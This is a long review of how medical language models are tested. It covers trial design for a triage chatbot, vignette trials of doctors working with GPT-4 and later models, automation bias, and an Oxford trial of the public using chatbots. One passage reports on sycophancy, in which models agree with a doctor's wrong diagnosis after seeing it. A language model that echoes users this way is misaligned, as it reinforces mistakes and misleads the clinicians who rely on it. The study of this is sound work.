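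The triage trial uses a frozen model. The service's contract fixes a dated version, the system prompt, the search library and the settings, and requires the developer to keep that version running until the last patient finishes. The software stores every conversation, and nothing from one patient's conversation carries over to the next. The settings should be the ones patients would have in ordinary use, because occasional odd answers are part of the risk. McKinney and colleagues recommend settings that keep random variation low, but that matters less in a trial.

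If the frozen version turns out to have a dangerous fault, someone authorised in the protocol (the trial's written plan) must change it. The researchers record the hour of the change so that they can separate the patients before it from those after it. Planned updates need different trial designs, which have their own problems.

### Who can be unaware of the assignment?

In a drug trial, identical tablets can prevent patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. This is called blinding. But people who talk to a chatbot know they are doing so, and so do the practice staff.

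Patients who know their assignment tend to report results that favour the new treatment. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, lack of blinding exaggerated patient-reported effects by 0.56 standard deviations on average. On a satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, a chatbot with no benefit could appear to gain about 1.1 points. Control patients who know they are not getting the new treatment also drop out more often, which leaves researchers with less data on the control group.

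The same problem affects the people who judge results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compared trials whose assessors knew which treatment each patient had received with trials whose assessors did not. For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on judgement, the ratio between their odds ratios was 0.64, so a treatment with no effect (an odds ratio of 1) would appear to cut the odds of a bad result by about a third if the assessors knew who had received it. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.43 to 0.96. Trials without blinding may also be worse in other ways that could explain the difference, but *The impact of blinding on trial results* reached a similar conclusion from comparisons within the same trials, where that explanation is much weaker. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* considers such bias unlikely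 for an outcome like death, because an assessor's opinion of the treatment doesn't affect whether a patient has died.

One small study of language models found no such effect. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital doctors rated models' answers to difficult questions about their own patients, and the median rating was 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew where an answer came from. But the blinded and unblinded stages used different questions, and in the unblinded stage the doctors had also held the conversations themselves, so the study did not isolate the effect of knowing the source. It could also have missed a difference of less than about a quarter to half a point. The doctors' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant, so high ratings are weak evidence of safety, even from experts who don't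 know the source.

In the triage trial, the patients and staff know the assignment, but the doctors who judge the outcomes do not. An assistant removes any mention of the chatbot or the phone line from the hospital records before these doctors read them. The statistician does not learn the assignment until the analysis is final.

### What to count

A process outcome measures how care was given, and a patient outcome measures what happened to the patient. For triage, a process outcome might be the share of patients advised to seek the level of care an expert panel would have chosen. McKinney and colleagues write that an outcome close to the model's advice is easier to attribute to the model, while an outcome such as death matters more but has many other causes. A process outcome also needs fewer patients, because bad advice is much more common than death. But it can mislead if patients don't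 follow the advice, or if the errors that remain are the most dangerous.

Even patient outcomes can be misleading. Emergency admissions to hospital, the first measure the service considers, could rise because a chatbot recognised more heart attacks, and might be low in the first days if it told everybody to stay at home. Return visits are ambiguous too, since patients may be following good advice, such as "come back if the fever hasn't gone by Friday".

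The service chooses a primary outcome of serious harm within 14 days, defined as death from any cause or late treatment of one of ten listed emergencies, such as stroke or sepsis. The protocol sets a time limit for each emergency, in hours from the patient's first contact, and treatment after that limit counts as late. Needless visits to the emergency department are a secondary outcome, so that the trial measures both kinds of triage error.

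An outcome that combines several events is called a composite. It gives the trial more events to compare, which helps when each kind is rare, but common and mild events can swamp the grave ones. Suppose that the service had added unplanned return visits, and that each patient counts once, under their worst event:

| Event within 14 days, per 10,000 patients | Phone line | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 16 |
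| Late treatment of an emergency | 30 | 44 |
| Unplanned return visit | 960 | 840 |
| Composite of all three | 1,000 | 900 |

The composite falls by 10% even though deaths and late treatments together rise by half, from 40 to 60. A composite should therefore combine events of roughly similar severity, and the results for each event should still appear separately in the report.

Deciding whether treatment was late means judging whether the patient really had sepsis and when it began. Two doctors from outside the region judge each case independently, using written definitions, and a third settles disagreements. They see the same kinds of records for both arms, so they don't read the chatbot's transcripts. If they did, they would know far more about what patients in the chatbot arm had said at first contact, and would probably find more missed warnings in that arm.

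The researchers must look equally hard for harm in both arms. They take deaths and admissions from regional records, which include patients who don't respond to surveys or are too ill to answer the phone. To find milder problems, they need to contact patients directly. For a trial of decision support in Kenyan clinics, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) describes a plan to call patients on days 3 and 14 to ask about symptoms, further care and safety concerns.

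### Watching for harm while the trial runs

A serious adverse event is a death, hospital admission or similarly grave event during a trial, whatever its cause. Events count regardless of cause because staff may wrongly attribute a death to old age if they like the chatbot, or to the chatbot if they dislike it. Researchers record every such event in both arms and compare the arms to see whether the chatbot arm has more than expected.

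Investigators also need to count the chatbot's errors separately from harm to patients, because a patient may ignore bad advice and come to no harm, or die after good advice. Liu and colleagues ask for an analysis of errors because AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and on a large scale. Only 27 of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed covered this in full. In the triage trial, a separate team of clinicians reads the conversation of every patient who had a serious adverse event, plus a random sample of the others to pick up near misses. The team also listens to recorded calls from the control practices, since receptionists make mistakes as well.

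An independent safety monitoring board, with doctors and a statistician who work for neither the service nor the developer, reviews the results of each arm during the trial and can recommend stopping early. The board needs a stopping rule before it sees any data, because testing the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a statistician tests a tool that has no effect five times as data build up, using the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 14%. Boards therefore usually require stronger evidence at early reviews. They may reasonably accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for declaring success.

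A few scheduled board meetings would be too slow to deal with software faults. If an update to the website hid the advice to call an ambulance, all 30 practices using the chatbot would have the fault within minutes. The researchers must therefore report any death or missed emergency to the board's chair within a day, and the chair can have the chatbot switched off.

### Who counts in which arm?

Many patients will not do what the trial assigned them to do. Suppose each arm has 10,000 patients, the chatbot makes no difference to anyone, and 40 patients in each arm come to serious harm. In the practices assigned to the chatbot, 6,000 patients use it and 4,000 give up on it and phone instead, often because they are older or feel too ill to type.

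| Group | Patients | Serious harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot practices, used it | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| Chatbot practices, phoned instead | 4,000 | 28 | 0.7% |
| All patients in chatbot practices | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All patients in control practices | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

An analyst who compares only the chatbot's users with the control arm will wrongly report that the chatbot halves serious harm. This comparison reintroduces the confounding that random assignment had removed, which also made simple comparisons of users with non-users unreliable. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids the problem by analysing all patients in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, whatever they then did. Here it correctly shows no difference.

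Intention to treat has a drawback that matters particularly for safety. Let a₁ and a₀ be the shares of patients who use a chatbot in the chatbot arm and the control arm, and let d be the change in risk for somebody who uses one. If d is the same for all users and for all the chatbots they use, and the assignment affects patients only through that use, the expected difference between the arms is

(a₁ − a₀) × d

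Suppose that chatbots cause 2 extra serious harms per 1,000 users, and that 60% of the chatbot arm and 10% of the control arm use one. An intention-to-treat analysis should then find only 0.5 × 2 = 1 extra harm per 1,000 patients. This kind of analysis tends to shrink apparent harm as much as apparent benefit, so it is cautious when the question is whether a treatment works but not when the question is whether a tool is safe. The problem is especially serious in a non-inferiority trial, which tries to show that the tool is not much worse. The triage trial should report the intention-to-treat result first, followed by that result divided by a₁ − a₀, the difference in chatbot use between the arms, as an estimate of the effect on users. Here the division also doubles the width of the confidence interval, so it doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

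### Registering the plan and reporting the trial

The researchers should commit to all of this before the first patient joins, by entering the trial in a public register and publishing the protocol. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report only the ones that came out well. If the chatbot had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). According to *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles*, CONSORT, the general guideline for reporting randomised trials, described registration as desirable in 2001 but did not add it to the checklist until 2010. The triage trial's register entry names the primary outcome, the method of analysis, the stopping rule and the exact version of the chatbot.

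Four guidelines deal with AI at different stages:

| Guideline | What it is for | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real patients | Intended use and users, safety, human factors |
| SPIRIT-AI | The protocol of a randomised trial | Planned version, inputs and outputs, users' skills, how people should act on the output |
| CONSORT-AI | The report of a randomised trial | 14 additions to CONSORT, including the version used, the handling of poor input and an analysis of errors |
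| CHART | Studies that put questions to a chatbot and judge its answers | Model and version, full prompts, dates and route of access, the standard for a good answer, harmful replies |

DECIDE-AI would apply to the triage chatbot's first weeks, when a nurse checks each recommendation before the patient sees it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts helped develop DECIDE-AI, and that one of its aims is to prepare for larger trials. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. If nurses at this stage keep overruling the chatbot on, say, feverish babies, the service should find out why before it starts a trial in 60 practices.

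SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are companion guidelines that set out much the same details to report, SPIRIT-AI before a trial and CONSORT-AI after it. The CONSORT-AI items also cover where the tool fits into care, how each site installed it, how its output affected decisions, and whether others can access it. Liu and colleagues left out systems that keep learning during use because, in 2020, they knew of no real examples in healthcare.

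CHART is the only one of the four guidelines written specifically for chatbots, but it does not cover randomised trials. The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) has 12 items with 39 parts. It advises researchers using other study designs to follow it alongside the guideline for their design until extensions are available. Jiang and colleagues followed CHART in their lung cancer study, which included no patients.

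The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) updated the general edition of SPIRIT, and CONSORT also got a new general edition that year, but CONSORT-AI still builds on the 2010 edition of CONSORT. The triage trial would also need the CONSORT extension for cluster trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* from ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists this extension among several for particular designs. As of October 2026, Ko and colleagues knew of no reporting guideline for randomised trials of language models. Two newer guidelines for research on such models, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN, cover many of the missing details, but neither is specifically for trials.

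Researchers don't yet follow existing reporting guidelines very well. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials of AI of all kinds and found that the median trial met 90% of CONSORT-AI. In the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed, researchers covered just under half of the applicable items in full. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ko and colleagues counted an item only if the report covered every part of it. Even so, only 23% of the reports they reviewed gave full details of the model version, and only 27% gave the system prompt. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output fed into decisions, but only 6 of the 38 on tools for patients and the public did, although those users have the least training in spotting a bad answer.

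Some of these gaps come from the guideline. A report can name the model's version, as CONSORT-AI requires, and still omit details that readers need to reproduce the tool. Ko and colleagues want reports to state the model and any other components, the version and dates of use, how it was accessed, the system prompt and the settings. If the developer of the triage chatbot refuses to publish its system prompt for commercial reasons, the service could have the monitoring board keep a sealed copy. If the developer later changes the product and cites the trial to sell it, someone could then check what the patients used.

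## Do doctors decide better on test cases when they have a language model?

Vignette trials avoid many of the difficulties of trials in working practices. No patient can come to harm, every doctor can face the same cases, and graders can mark all the answers against the same standard. Doctors in these trials now usually score higher with a language model than without one. But the model alone tends to score at least as well as the doctors who use it, so it is unclear what the doctor adds.

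### The GPT-4 trials

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US doctors at the end of 2023, about half of them still in training. All of them could use their normal references, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. For each case they wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. The researchers replaced terms that would give the answer away, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash. Graders marked the answers without knowing whether the doctor had access to GPT-4.

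Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial found no significant benefit, though a gain of several points would also fit its data. In an exploratory comparison, the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 themselves. Its median score was 92%, and the adjusted difference from the doctors without it was 16 points (2 to 30).

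The same group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about treatment and further tests, which often have no single right answer. It assigned 92 doctors to GPT-4 plus conventional resources or to conventional resources alone, and gave them five cases in which information arrived in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and the others 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). They also took about two minutes longer per case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors who used it.

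The graders gave credit for good answers and took nothing off for bad ones, so a doctor could score higher by adding a useful blood test to a plan that still included a dangerous prescription. The higher scores therefore do not show that the doctors' plans became safer. In a separate rating of possible harm, 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could have led to severe harm.

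*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) points out that the two trials may have reached different results because of differences in the tasks, the information available or the scoring. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested a model from 2023 with doctors who had little practice using it. In the diagnostic trial, 8 of the 50 doctors had never used a language model.

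### Training, workflow and newer models

One response to the disappointing result of 2024 was to teach doctors how to use the model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. According to LUMS, a Pakistani university whose staff worked on the trial, all the doctors first had 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise the model's mistakes. Researchers then randomly chose which doctors could use GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (22.8 to 32.2).

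That is far larger than the American results, but the trial can't show that training made the difference, because both arms received it. The model was also newer, and the control doctors scored much lower than the 74% in the first American trial, which left more room for improvement.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) changed how doctors and the model worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis. Of the 70 US doctors, 27 saw the model's opinion before they answered, and 43 answered first and could then revise. The cases and marking scheme were the same as in the 2024 trial. Doctors scored 85% when the model went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with conventional resources.

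The order made no significant difference to the overall score, which was 3.0 points higher when doctors saw the model's opinion first (−1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, these doctors scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

This trial had no separate control arm. The 75% comes from answers that doctors in the second-opinion arm wrote before they saw the model's. These doctors knew they would get another attempt, and part of their later improvement may have come from looking at the case again. A fairer comparison would also give control doctors a second look, without the model.

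These are the results of the four trials:

| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 2 (−4 to 8) | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, management | 36% | 43% | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) | 44% |
| *LLM-trained physicians*, diagnosis | 43% | 71% | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) | 11.5 points above doctors with the model |
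| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) | 87% |

In a more recent experiment with a much stronger model, Wu and colleagues gave 101 US generalist physicians cases from their NOHARM benchmark. Each physician answered six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked, including AI. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in their ability largely cancel out. The physicians did significantly better in both conditions that allowed AI, although the gains were modest and many of them made little use of it. They still scored below the leading models working alone.

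Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a setting closer to an ordinary consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from GPT-4o. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. They included the right one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6).

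This probably overstates the benefit in practice. The unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, and a doctor with three guesses can copy a possibility from the screen without believing it. The difference was less clear for the first diagnosis alone, at 57.0% against 47.8%, and the data were also consistent with no effect. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

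At least two finished trials do not seem to have published results. PRECISE compares OpenEvidence, a medical search and answer platform, with GPT-4. Its registry entry, reproduced in Tundra Space's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*, lists 41 participants and a completion date of 30 December 2025. PRECISE will not show whether doctors do better with OpenEvidence than without AI, because both arms use AI. Syfrah (2026), a directory of trials, lists a larger trial that finished in January 2025, in which 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands answered vignettes with GPT-4o or from their own knowledge. If trials with less striking results are slower to appear, the published ones will make the models look more helpful than they are.

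Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, tried to combine the evidence published up to June 2025. They found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, only two of which reported a comparable score for diagnosis or management. Across those two, clinicians with a model scored 4.9 points higher on average (0.7 to 9.1). But the prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, ran from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. Two studies give almost no information about how much results vary between settings.

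Wang and colleagues also found that language models improved the quality of clinical documentation but that factual error rates remained high, at about 26–36%. These rates apply to documentation, not diagnoses. They show that a better-written note can still contain false statements, which a doctor may rely on at the next visit.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that AI has not improved doctors' open-ended diagnostic reasoning. This conclusion now seems too pessimistic, because it depends entirely on the 2024 trial. In all the later trials, doctors who had a model did better, although most of these trials are small and the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

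### Why a doctor with a model can do worse than the model

A doctor working with a good model could score lower than the model alone for several reasons, and the best direct evidence is for ignored advice. Wu and colleagues read the transcripts of physicians' conversations with GPT-5.4 and found many cases in which the physician left out an appropriate recommendation from the model. They calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the model achieved. The physicians therefore knew things that the model had missed, but lost points by leaving out good advice it had given them.

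It's harder to say why they left it out. Some may have thought a recommendation too obvious to write down, or outside what a specialist had to answer, in which case the scoring is partly at fault. But a doctor who skims a long reply and misses the one important test has made a real error, and the scores don't show which happened.

The doctors may also have gained little because they asked the model poor questions. In the 2024 trial, the researchers wrote and refined the instructions for GPT-4 working alone, while the doctors had to work out their own. A doctor who asks "What causes a lacy rash?" gets a list of causes that doesn't take into account the patient's cardiac procedure last week. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors in how to ask could help, or that hospitals could build good instructions into the software. Everett and colleagues had their doctors paste in the whole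 case, and the doctors then scored close to the model. This result fits the explanation, although their trial also changed several other things. Sánchez points out that nobody measured why the doctors in the 2024 trial gained so little.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees or thinks of. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia may treat the model's suggestion of a blood clot as a remote possibility. Language models can anchor too. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases where GPT-4 was given those answers, its own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where it was given only the case.

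A model's agreement should reassure a doctor only if the model reached its answer independently. A doctor who asks for a second opinion on a wrong diagnosis, and gets the same diagnosis back, will become more confident in the mistake. In their preprint, Everett and colleagues (2025) connect this problem with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human approval can encourage. Software could avoid the problem by showing the model the doctor's answer only after the model has given its own.

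### What happens when the advice is wrong

Average scores combine the cases in which a model helped the doctor with those in which it misled them. In the second-opinion arm of the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the doctor consulted the model and fell in 8%. Almost all the falls were one point out of four. The model seems to have helped more than it misled, but the scores don't show whether any of the falls would have mattered to a patient.

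Researchers measure automation bias directly by planting errors in a model's suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One arm received the model's normal suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious, deliberate errors in three of the cases. Doctors in the second arm scored significantly lower.

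NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. Because the researchers also planted errors in only half of the cases, the average drop understates the effect of reading a wrong suggestion. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from the model's errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

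The largest measured drops in accuracy come from image reading. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real system that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust, so these drops are probably near the upper end of what could happen.

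A model can also mislead a doctor by leaving something out. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader detected 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen the images to include many errors. Still, most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in language models were omissions, and nobody has yet shown how well doctors notice them.

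A doctor can give the same wrong answer as a model without automation bias, because a difficult case can mislead both. In the Spanish simulation, when the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The best estimate of the harm from automation bias is therefore the 17-point difference, and even that could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 0.89 to 5.19).

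Doctors may also be no more likely to follow wrong advice from a machine than from a colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. But a faulty model can give the same wrong advice in thousands of clinics on the same day.

### Should the model decide alone?

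GPT-4 scored 92% by itself and doctors who used it scored 76%, which suggests that removing the doctor might be safest. This argument has become stronger as models have improved. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management cases, against 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. Microsoft's MAI-DxO also had a large lead over doctors on hard diagnostic cases. Other fields show a similar pattern. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in many fields, which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the person and the AI.

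A simple model shows why a doctor's review gets harder to justify as accuracy rises. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let r be the chance that the doctor turns a right answer into a wrong one, and c the chance that the doctor corrects a wrong answer. The accuracy of the two together is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if (1 − p)c is greater than pr. Suppose that the doctor spoils 5% of the right answers.

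| Model's accuracy | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Wrong answers available to correct | Share the doctor must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| 98% | 49 | 20 | Impossible |

If the model were right 98% of the time, this doctor would lower accuracy even when catching all its mistakes. The doctor could do better by overruling the model less often, but people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them. Another model might check the advice better than a doctor. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's advice could reduce errors, particularly when the models came from different companies and the final reviewer was strong.

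The calculation counts all errors equally, but safety depends on how severe they are. Suppose the model is right in 98% of 1,000 cases, and the doctor corrects 10 of its 20 errors but changes 49 right answers to wrong ones. If the 10 were missed heart attacks and the 49 were unnecessary follow-up visits, the doctor has made the patients much safer while making the decisions less accurate. The vignette trials mostly report total scores, so we can't tell from them whether doctors' changes to the model's answers make patients more or less safe.

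The marking scheme also favours a model that writes a lot. Everett and colleagues, who reused the scheme from the 2024 trial, describe a 19-point scale with only four points for the final diagnosis and next steps. The rest are for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. A language model can fill in such a form in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may know the answer but write little in much of the form. The 92% comes from only 18 answers, three for each of the six cases.

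The 89% for o1 was compared with physicians' scores that match those in the earlier management trial, in which the physicians had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone did no better than those physicians, so the comparison shows that o1 was much better than GPT-4, but not how well physicians would do with o1.

More fundamentally, a doctor had already gathered and written up the facts given to the "model alone" in these trials, as in most benchmarks. The trials compared doctor and model only on the remaining work, where a language model is strongest. In a clinic, the doctor might notice that the patient is grey and sweating, or that he looks at his wife before answering questions about alcohol. Vignettes leave out the information a doctor could add, so they can't measure its value. They also leave out things that make doctors worse, such as seeing their thirtieth patient of the day, and it isn't obvious which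 omission matters more.

The trials also don't show what would happen after a mistake, because a set of six written cases includes no follow-up visits. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug may see the patient again a few days later and change it. Whether a model acting alone would arrange that visit and recognise the problem depends on the whole service around it.

None of this shows that a doctor must approve every decision. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, an AI system examined 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The task was narrow and the system was not a language model, but the trial shows that researchers can test an autonomous system on real patients. A language model meant to act alone also needs testing on real patients, randomly assigned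 to the model, to a doctor with the model, or to usual care. The case for trying the model alone is stronger where there are too few doctors and the alternative may be a long wait.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. Sánchez identified only one study with direct evidence of this, a study of software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced specialists in Poland performed without the software, before and after their clinics introduced it. The specialists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

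The study was not randomised, and differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. It also can't show whether the loss lasts, or whether doctors who discuss diagnoses with a language model lose skill in a similar way. If they do, later trials will be harder to interpret. Doctors who had used a model for years would perform worse in a control arm without it than they did before they had it. The trial would then overstate the model's original benefit, because some of the measured improvement would only make up for skill the doctors had lost by using it.

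## Do members of the public make better decisions with a chatbot?

Most members of the public lack the training that doctors can use to check a language model's advice, and they also have to work out which symptoms to mention. In the best-known trial of how they manage, run from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) found that people with a chatbot were no better at choosing where to go for care than people who used their usual sources, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

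### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Others covered gallstones, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and the common cold. Each scenario included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out the relevant facts. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each, from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that each patient might have.

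Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One arm used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control arm could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per arm.

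For each scenario, participants chose a disposition and named all the medical conditions they thought relevant. A disposition counted as right only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. The conditions counted as right if at least one was on the doctors' combined list, and wrong guesses were not penalised. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions.

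| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

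On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. The people who used them were much worse at naming relevant conditions and somewhat worse at choosing the right disposition.

The control arm did better than the three chatbot arms combined at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control arm's score at more than 40%. Controls were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. None of the three chatbot arms differed significantly from the control arm on disposition. Across the whole trial, participants chose the right disposition 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every arm tended to choose too low a level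 of care.

For safety, a person's choice of care matters more than whether they can name their condition. Somebody with bleeding around the brain who goes to hospital is in the right place, even if they think they have a migraine. The trial gives no sign that chatbots led people to worse choices of care, on average, than the sources they would otherwise have used. Bean and colleagues write on their project's web page that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment", but their results support that only for naming conditions, not for choosing care.

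The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect on disposition either. With 600 answers per arm, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way for each comparison between one model and the control arm. If a chatbot had sent an extra 4 people in 100 to the right place, or to the wrong one, the trial could easily have failed to detect it.

### Where the right answers got lost

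The table shows two separate losses. When the researchers typed in the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with participants they mentioned one only about 69% of the time. Participants then named one in fewer than 35% of their final answers. So about 26 points disappeared before the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 disappeared afterwards. (The 69% includes any mention at all, even of a condition that the chatbot thought unlikely, so some of these participants may simply have been following its advice.)

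To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. In a scenario about gallstones, one participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

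The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a right answer and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, the model wrote mainly about a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

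The most widely reported example concerns two participants who used GPT-4o for the student's headache scenario. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), The Star's reprint of a *New York Times* article, gives their messages. One participant described a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o told this participant to go to an emergency room because the cause could be meningitis or bleeding in the brain.

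GPT-4o gave opposite advice in response to two messages that Bean and colleagues present as very similar. Only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a bleed, so a doctor would also worry more about that message. The reply to the first was still dangerous, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis however it began. GPT-4o could have asked how the headache started, but did not.

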